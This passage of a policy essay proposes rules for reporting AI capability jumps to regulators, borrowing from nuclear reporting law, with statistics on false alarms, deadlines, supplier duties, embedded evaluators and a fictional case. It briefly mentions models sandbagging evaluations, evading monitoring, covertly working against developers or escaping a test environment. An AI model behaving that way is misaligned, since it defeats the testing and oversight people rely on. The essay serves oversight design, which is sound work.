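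Research speed therefore fits better in a periodic report. Each quarter, a developer could report how long its last few model generations took to develop, what share of its experiments AI agents started, and how much of the agents' work its staff later discarded. A regulator could see a gradual change in those figures without having to prove that the company had crossed a threshold on a particular day.

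### The start of internal deployment

A developer usually knows when its staff begin to use a new model, because someone has to give them access. Google's framework singles out "high-risk" internal deployment, which includes using a model to automate AI research. OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and outside release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

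Anthropic comes closest to a timed duty. It promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. The promise applies only to risks concerning automated research or AI that acts against its developer's wishes. Deployment is an observable action, but the trigger is still a judgement because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination.

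A legal trigger could leave out the judgement. A report might fall due when a model is first able, outside a test, to change training code or start experiments without a person approving each action. The report would then come before the model had done much research, even if nobody had noticed anything remarkable about it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of the company's best released model. If staff put the November model to work on research that month, this trigger would have covered it regardless of its loss, computing power or any threshold.

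Most internal deployments involve no jump, which is a drawback of using them as the trigger. A company that gives its researchers a slightly better version every week would send 52 notices a year, and officials would soon stop reading them closely. The drafter could require a notice only for a new training run or a large change in what the model is allowed to do. Applying either limit would still take some judgement, though less than deciding whether research has "substantially" accelerated.

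Companies could also describe real work as testing. The NRC faced a similar problem with safety equipment, and it distinguishes activations caused by real conditions from those caused by false signals. An AI reporting rule could count a model's work as real if anyone keeps the output, whatever the project is called. This would include cases where the company merges the model's code into its training system or relies on the results of experiments the model ran.

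### Test scores above the trend

A rise in test scores is the most literal form of a capability jump. Using it as a trigger requires no theory about what is dangerous, but it does require a trend to compare with and a score that means the same thing each time.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is about four months of progress at that rate.

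Whether that was a jump depends on the comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra about two months before Fable 5.2, and the trend would have predicted a gain of a little over two points over that time. The gain over the previous record was about twice that. If the previous record was below the trend line, part of the gain was catching up to the trend. Anthropic might also have compared Fable 5.2 with its own previous model, which would give a third result. A rule has to state which comparison to use and how large a gap must be to count as more than noise.

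#### How the test setup changes the score

A model's score also depends on the instructions, tools and computing time testers give it. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score.

The same model's score on the same test differed by almost 30 points depending on the setup. The setup also affected which company appeared to be ahead, since Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard one. A developer could avoid a report by running the standard version, or seek publicity by running the adapted one, without misreporting a number.

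Computing time has a similar effect. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines charts that show scores rising as a model uses more computation to answer. Each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation, so apparently steady improvement can require a very steep rise in computation. According to the essay, OpenAI's o1 probably did better than brute force would have, but the data OpenAI had shared were not enough to tell by how much.

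The choice of test questions also matters. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Once a model has a perfect score, the test cannot measure further gains. If a developer switches to a harder test, its scores may fall even though its model has improved.

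A reporting rule should apply to what a model can do with the company's best setup, because staff will use that setup for real work. A better setup will sometimes produce a jump without a new model, and that jump should still count. If an existing model can suddenly do a month of research unsupervised, the company should report it whether the cause was more training or better tools.

### False alarms in numbers

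Even with a fixed setup, some results will beat the forecast by luck. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests a month, or 240 a year, on its newest model and forecasts each score in advance. When nothing unusual has happened, the results scatter around the forecasts in a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the typical size of that scatter. On a 400-question test that a model should get half right, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

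If the developer must report any score at least two standard deviations above the forecast, the trigger on that test is 55 percent. The chance of reaching it by luck is about 2.3 percent per test, so 240 tests a year would produce about 5.5 false reports. That is more than the 3.6 calls a year that an average US reactor makes for all its events.

The developer could instead run a second, independent test whenever the first one exceeds the trigger, and report only if both exceed it. The chance that both do so by luck is 2.3 percent of 2.3 percent, or about one in 1,900. False reports fall to about 0.12 a year, or one every eight years.

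This accuracy makes real improvements easier to miss. If a model has improved by exactly two standard deviations, its expected score is at the trigger, so a single test has a 50 percent chance of exceeding it, and two tests have a 25 percent chance of both doing so. The table compares these rules with a third, in which the developer runs a single test but has to report only at 3.28 standard deviations.

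| Rule | False reports a year | Chance of catching a jump of two standard deviations | Chance of catching a jump of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test above 2 | 5.5 | 50% | 84% |
| Two independent tests above 2 | 0.12 | 25% | 71% |
| One test above 3.28 | 0.12 | 10% | 39% |

Repeating the test is better than raising the threshold. The last two rules produce the same number of false reports, but the rule with a second test catches far more of the real jumps. In a year without jumps, the developer would have to repeat only five or six tests.

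It isn't clear that a regulator should want so few false reports. Suppose a developer has two real jumps a year, each of two standard deviations and each showing up in one test. Under the single-test rule, the regulator would get one true report and about 5.5 false ones a year. Under the two-test rule, it would get one true report every two years and miss three jumps out of four. If each false report cost as much as a nuclear telephone call, about $2,500 for both sides combined, the false reports would cost roughly $14,000 a year. Reports on AI would cost more, but the total would still be trivial for a company training frontier models, so the real limit is how many reports officials can read carefully.

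Repeated testing also helps, because a real improvement lasts, unlike a lucky score. If the developer repeats the same test every month, the single-test rule has an 88 percent chance of catching the jump within three months, and the two-test rule has a 58 percent chance. Both figures assume that the developer does not raise its forecasts in the meantime to match the new scores.

The calculation depends heavily on the second test being independent. A leaked answer key, a bug in the scoring program or an unusually generous setup could raise both scores. If the errors in the two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the two-test rule produces about one false report a year instead of one every eight years. The second test should therefore use different questions, and preferably a different team.

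### Why developers might test less

The fewer tests a developer runs, the fewer reports it has to make. If the developer in the example tested every three months instead of every month, it would run 80 tests a year and its false reports would fall from 5.5 to 1.8 a year. But the average time between a jump and the next test would rise from two weeks to six. The developer could also reduce its reports without testing less often, by giving the model fewer tools or less time in each test.

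This incentive is stronger for some tests than for others. Companies want to know how good their models are at coding and research, and they advertise the results, so they will probably keep running those tests whatever the law requires. Tests of how far a model could help with a weapon have less commercial value, and a bad result can lead to costly security measures, so a reporting duty is most likely to discourage these tests.

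Nuclear regulators deal with this by making tests compulsory. A plant's technical specifications set a schedule for testing safety equipment, so an operator cannot avoid discovering a broken pump by not testing it. Under the NRC's presumption about late tests, the operator also gains nothing by delaying a test, at least in principle.

An AI rule could likewise schedule a test every month and another before any internal deployment for AI research. Google already checks versions of its models for significant capability changes after a round of post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, so a schedule tied to training need not be a great burden. The developer would have to report a missed test, and if a late test revealed a jump, the reporting deadline would be counted from the date the test was due.

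AI evaluations have two problems that pump tests don't. The training data may come to include the test questions, and the model may do worse on an evaluation than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework calls the second problem "sandbagging" and lists it as a danger that needs more research. If the company cannot overcome sandbagging, the framework calls for a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. A reporting rule could do the same and treat the upper estimate as the score.

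Writing the schedule would also be harder. A plant's licence can specify how much water a pump must deliver, and that figure may stay the same for decades. Leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it was new in March 2026, and within eight months one of them had a perfect score. A regulator would need the power to replace tests quickly without passing a new rule each time.

### The objection that nobody agrees on a baseline

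The most serious objection to making jumps reportable is that AI developers have not agreed on a baseline for measuring them. A nuclear operator and the NRC settle the plant's limits before the reactor starts. AI companies use different tests, setups and forecasts, and they change them often. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after releasing the model (OpenAI, 2026). If a rule measured jumps against a company's own forecasts, the company could comply without reporting anything by forecasting large gains.

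The dispute over pretraining loss shows how hard it would be to create a common scale. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan considers only the slopes of the loss curves comparable, not the loss values. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into many more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. This makes each piece easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look better on a simple comparison.

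These are good reasons not to write a single number of points into law for the whole industry. They are weaker objections to a rule that compares each company with itself. The NRC accepted such a baseline for the failed fuel rods, when it compared the number of failures with an estimate that the plant's own staff had made for that plant alone.

An AI developer could likewise file a forecast with the regulator before each major round of tests. If its forecasts were honest median estimates, about half of the results should beat them. The chance that four or fewer of 20 independent results would beat them is about 0.6 percent, so a regulator could detect a company that regularly inflated its forecasts within about a year. The company could still inflate only the forecast that mattered most. To detect that, inspectors would have to compare the forecast with what the company had told its own managers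 and investors.

Changes to the tests are easier to handle. When a developer adopts a new test or setup, it can also use it to test its previous model. Suppose the old model scores 40 percent on the old setup and 60 percent on the new one, and the new model scores 75 percent on the new setup. Of the 35-point rise, 20 points come from the setup and 15 from the model. The developer needs to keep its old models to make this comparison, which costs little.

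The companies may also be moving towards shared measures. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In an independent commentary, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) considers pretraining loss a good candidate for one of several measures. So far these are proposals, and both companies would be choosing the measures others use to judge them.

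A drafter can require a notice at the start of internal deployment without waiting for agreement on a baseline. If each notice included the developer's forecasts and results, on both the standard setup and the developer's best one, the notices would give the regulator the data for a baseline. The regulator could then define a reportable jump after a year or two of observing ordinary progress. The drawback is that the first large jump may come while the regulator is still learning what to expect.

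## Setting deadlines, recipients and supplier duties for AI reports

A regulator must decide when a report is due, who receives it and which other companies must also report, even while it is still learning what a capability jump looks like. The rule below is an illustration that nobody has proposed in this form. It copies the nuclear rules except where reports under them came late or never came.

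A developer would have to report a test score well above the forecast it had filed with the regulator. It would also have to report when a new model starts doing AI research inside the company without a person approving each step.

| Report | When it is due | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent notice | Four hours after staff see the danger | Warn likely targets, call in other agencies, press the company to isolate the model |
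| Notice of internal deployment | Before the model starts the work | Check the forecast and ask what the model may do unsupervised |
| Notice of a jump | Three days after a second test confirms it, and at most 14 days after the first credible indication | Ask for another test, send a specialist, ask the company to restrict the model |
| Written account | 60 days after the first credible indication | Compare developers, look for patterns, revise the triggers |

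### Matching each deadline to a possible action

An urgent notice is useful only if someone outside the company could act on the danger that day. The urgent category would therefore cover stolen weights, a model that had escaped its developer's control, and a new hacking ability in a model that customers already use. It would not cover a leap in the research ability of a model kept inside a secure building, because an official who heard about it immediately would have nobody to warn.

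The NRC allows one hour for declared emergencies, when state agencies may have to act on an evacuation plan. AI incidents have no such plan, so the deadline could be four hours, the NRC's period for less urgent events. That should still let the people who saw the event report it themselves. A much shorter deadline would take them away from isolating the model. The notice could state in five lines which model was involved, what it did, where it is running, who could be hurt and whom to call back.

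If a capability jump stays inside the company, the company can take days to report it, but probably not months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. At twice the earlier rate, a company makes about a month of progress at the old pace in 14 days, and would make four and a half months of progress in the 69 days that a nuclear supplier can take before its first notice.

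The same investigation suggests that a 60-day account may explain little. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 78 days and held about 15 interviews, but their estimates of the growth in Anthropic's capability index still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. A developer would often have to file its account without knowing the cause, as the South Texas operator did after its reactor trip. It should then state what it does not know and supply the missing information within another 60 days.

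### Starting the clock at the first credible indication

A credible indication would be a score above the trigger on a scheduled test. It could also be a statement by an employee, evaluator or supplier that the model has shown an ability its developer did not expect. The clock would start when a person first saw the result or heard the statement, whereas under Part 21 it starts when the documentation is complete.

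Staff would then have up to 14 days to evaluate it. If a second, independent test confirmed the jump on day 4, the notice would be due on day 7. If the second test did not show the jump and nobody involved disagreed, the developer would record the episode and send no notice. If staff still disagreed on day 14, the developer would have to send the notice and mark it unconfirmed. Two weeks is normally long enough to repeat a test, but not always long enough to settle the question. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm critical hacking ability in Astra after finding that it could not rule it out.

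The limit matters because a company can have serious doubts for a long time without reaching a conclusion. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's best guess was slightly under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

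METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date. It was published in November, 113 days later. The review also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the wait probably did no harm. But a rule that required a report only after a completed evaluation would not have required one in August, even though the sentence in the private version would have counted as a credible indication.

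Starting the clock early does produce more false reports. The developer in the earlier example, which runs 240 tests a year, gets about 5.5 high scores a year by luck. Most would never be reported, because a second test would come back normal within days. Suppose one second test in five takes longer than two weeks. The developer would then send about 1.1 unconfirmed notices a year because of lucky scores, plus about 0.1 where the second test was also high by luck. Six developers would together send about seven false notices a year, or perhaps eleven if the paired tests tended to share errors. A small office could read that many, and its staff would get some practice in handling notices.

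The NRC changed some of its reporting deadlines in 2024 to reduce retractions. The illustrative rule would accept retractions and make them easy. A developer could withdraw a notice at any time by explaining why the model had not made the jump, and the original would stay on file beside the explanation. The regulator could not fine a developer for an honest mistake, or treat the notice as an admission that the model had crossed a threshold in the developer's safety framework. A developer could not retract a notice because it had since taken tools away from the model, just as a nuclear plant cannot retract a report of a failed pump because it has since repaired the pump.

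### Which suppliers should have to report

AI developers depend on other companies, as nuclear plants do, and some of those companies will learn things that the developer has not noticed.

| Supplier | What it could know | Whom it should tell |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | How much computing an account uses, and whether machines start that nobody seems to have ordered | The developer at once, and the regulator within four hours if the developer cannot explain it |
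| Outside evaluator | Test results, sometimes before the developer has them | The developer at once, and the regulator within three days |
| Contractor that writes or grades tests | Leaked answers, scoring errors, and which developers use the test | Every affected customer within three days |
| Developer whose model others build on | Hidden abilities or flaws in the original model | Known customers and the regulator within three days |
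| Company that builds on that model | What the model can do after changes | The original developer and the regulator within three days |

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which developers train and run models. They usually cannot tell what a customer's model can do, and requiring them to guess would produce many useless reports. They are better able to notice when a model, or someone who has stolen a copy of one, uses machines without permission.

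An evaluator that tests models on its own systems also has reason to report because it may be the first to see a model break out of the test environment. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* points out that independent testing creates another security boundary, since one company may own the model and another the test environment.

Test writers resemble Rosemount, which could detect a rare fault because all its customers returned their failed units. A contractor that sells the same questions to four developers can discover that the answers have leaked, whereas each developer alone would see only its own surprising score. The contractor needs to keep a list of its customers for as long as they rely on the test's results. A fixed period, such as the ten years in Part 21, could be too short.

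When one company builds on another's model, the original developer knows how it trained the model, but the other company knows what the model can do with new training or tools. Part 21 does not require a plant to tell its supplier about a deviation that is harmless in the plant's own use. An AI rule should require a company to tell the original developer about a capability jump even if it is harmless in the company's own use. A developer that has published its model's weights for anyone to download has no customer list, so it would have to warn users publicly, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

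Part 21 applies to suppliers through their contracts, and an AI rule could do the same. A supplier would have duties only if its contract stated that the rule applied, and developers would have to include that clause when they bought any of these services for a frontier model. The rule would not cover makers of chips and ordinary office software, much as Part 21 does not cover manufacturers of commercial-grade parts. The notice periods would start when the supplier first saw the problem, with no 60-day evaluation beforehand.

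### Keeping one report from replacing another

A single event could fall under this rule, the three state laws and the EU's code of practice. A developer should be able to send one message to several authorities if it names each rule and includes the information each requires. The three-day notice would fit the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. An evaluation under an incident rule that led to no report would not satisfy the duty to report jumps, because § 21.2(c) let nuclear defects go unreported by accepting such evaluations.

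A company may first disclose an AI capability jump under another law, such as securities law. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a statement in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Investors received Anthropic's statement, but no law required the company to send it to an office that assesses AI risks.

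An AI rule could borrow the NRC's news-release criterion and require developers to give notice before they tell investors or the press about a jump. Compliance would be easy to check because the date of the public statement is known.

### Officers, staff and records

One named senior officer should be responsible for the reports, as under Part 21. Staff would enter every credible indication in a log, and the officer would have to sign the log each week. This would keep the officer informed from the start and prevent them from later claiming ignorance of an entry they had signed.

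Anyone who works on the models should be able to report to the regulator in confidence, including contractors, outside evaluators and the training engineers whom California's law might not protect. No confidentiality agreement should prevent such a report.

The developer would keep its evaluations for five years, including those that led to no report, along with the test setups, transcripts and old models needed to repeat them. Inspectors would need these records to check whether a high score that the developer had dismissed was a false alarm or a real jump in capability.

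### Evaluators inside the companies

A log contains only what staff chose to enter, so a rule must also let outsiders look for what is missing. AI companies have recently started to give some outsiders internal access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, miss risks that arise during internal deployment. It adds that such testers could not have caught the cause of July's attack on Hugging Face.

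On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

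These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic redacted nothing. METR began its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) two months before the announcement, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

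OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ and appear in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Notable limit or condition |
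|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people look for four months at whether models covertly work against their developer | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It works within agreed access and resources |
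| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

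Transluce's limit on internal models would matter most for capability jumps, because a jump would first appear in those models. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is some safeguard, but the committee is part of the organisation under review. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is a reasonable ground for delaying publication, but it should not delay a confidential report to a government.

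NRC resident inspectors have a much stronger position. Under 10 CFR 50.70, a licensee must give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors work for the government, so the licensee cannot end their posting or edit their findings. An AI company can do both to some degree with an outside evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, which is the most persuasive part of the criticism. Gyges also objects to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, ties that METR itself discloses.

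Funding is another difficulty. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its investigation, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Resident inspectors have limits, since some misunderstood the defect rule in the same way as the licensees they inspected. The NRC also does not count a conversation with an inspector as a notification, and an AI rule should not count a conversation with an embedded evaluator as one either. A developer would still have to send its notice even if an evaluator had seen the test result first. The evaluator would have its own duty to tell the regulator, which no contract could remove.

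### Who would take the call, and what they could do

Someone must be awake to receive urgent notices. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. Filling those shifts with AI specialists would be a poor use of their time if developers sent only a handful of urgent notices a year. California's emergency office already runs a warning centre day and night for fires and earthquakes, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has long run a similar operations centre. Either could take the call and then contact a specialist from a short list. The specialist is needed to judge whether the company's account makes sense, as an NRC officer does with a call from a reactor.

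The official would then need some power to act. California, New York and Illinois can seek penalties for violations, but their laws do not let them order a developer to stop using a model. The European Commission can demand information and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, though these powers may not cover a model that the company uses only for its own research.

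Britain has technical expertise but relies on developers' cooperation. A Foreign Office minister said in a written answer on 3 December that the government's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British institute for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

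A parliamentary committee ran into the same problem when it asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's investigation. White (2026) declined for the company on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic had a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker one for withholding it from officials who could keep it confidential. A reporting rule would need to settle this in advance by giving the recipient everything and restricting what it may pass on.

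AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. For most notices under the illustrative rule, the regulator would need only a modest power, such as requiring human approval, for up to 14 days, of any changes a model makes to training code while the developer repeats a test.

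Such a power gives developers a reason not to report. The regulator could reduce that problem by imposing the restriction whenever it learned of a jump, from any source, and for longer if the developer had hidden it. Without the power, a four-hour notice would still let officials warn hospitals or electric utilities about a hacking threat, but early notice of an internal research jump would be worth much less.

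### A fictional case

Suppose the rule is in force in 2028 and a developer called Corran has a new model, C5. In a test before deployment, C5 completes 39 percent of a set of research tasks; the forecast was 40 percent. Corran sends a routine notice of internal deployment on 1 March, and C5 starts running training experiments the next day.

On 6 March, staff give C5 new software that lets it work longer on each task. It now completes 92 of the 150 tasks, or 61 percent. Chance alone would move the score by about 4 points, so the trigger is set at 48 percent. The new score exceeds it and is the first credible indication. A separate team runs a second test of 100 different tasks, where the trigger is about 50 percent. On 13 March, the team reports a score of 47 percent.

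The head of research thinks the first score was inflated because C5 had seen some of the answers in training. The head of safety points out that the second team used the old software, and both could be right.

Two days later Dunmore, the contractor that wrote the first set of tasks, sends a notice that the answers to 30 of them have been on a public website since January. Dunmore has warned all four developers that bought the set. C5 solved all 30, and excluding them removes nearly half of the amount by which C5 beat expectations. Its score falls to 62 out of 120, or 52 percent, which is still above the trigger of about 49 percent for a test of that length.

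Another of Dunmore's customers reported a jump in February after a score of 54 percent on the same tasks. After Dunmore's warning, the company removes the leaked tasks, the score drops to 43 percent, and the company retracts its notice with an explanation. It might never have found the mistake alone.

Corran's managers still disagree on 20 March, day 14, so the responsible officer sends an unconfirmed notice with both scores and Dunmore's warning. The next day the regulator asks for a repeat of the second test with the new software, and requires a person to approve C5's changes to training code until the result is in. C5 scores 58 percent on 27 March, which confirms the jump, and Corran reports it within three days. In its written account, due on 5 May, Corran describes the effect of the new software but does not yet explain why C5 gained so much more from it than the previous model had.

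Now suppose the reporting period starts only when an evaluation is complete, and evaluations have no time limit. Nobody outside Corran is asking for a repeat test, so Corran puts it off until 28 April while it does other work.

| | Clock starts at the first credible indication | Clock starts when the evaluation is complete |
|---|---|---|
| First notice of the jump due | 20 March | 1 May |
| Time C5 works unsupervised after its first high score | 15 days | At least 56 days |
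| Written account due | 5 May | 27 June |
| If the repeat test had been normal | One notice and one retraction | No report |

Starting the clock later delays the report to the regulator by 42 days. If Corran were improving its models at twice the old pace, it would make as much progress in those 42 days as it used to make in nearly three months, partly through experiments that C5 had run itself.

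Corran might also never have repeated the test. After Dunmore's warning, the head of research could have attributed the whole result to leaked answers and closed the evaluation on 15 March. Under the later clock, no notice would have been due, and the head of safety's objection would have stayed in Corran's files. Under the earlier clock, that objection alone would have kept the evaluation open, and the notice would have been due on day 14.
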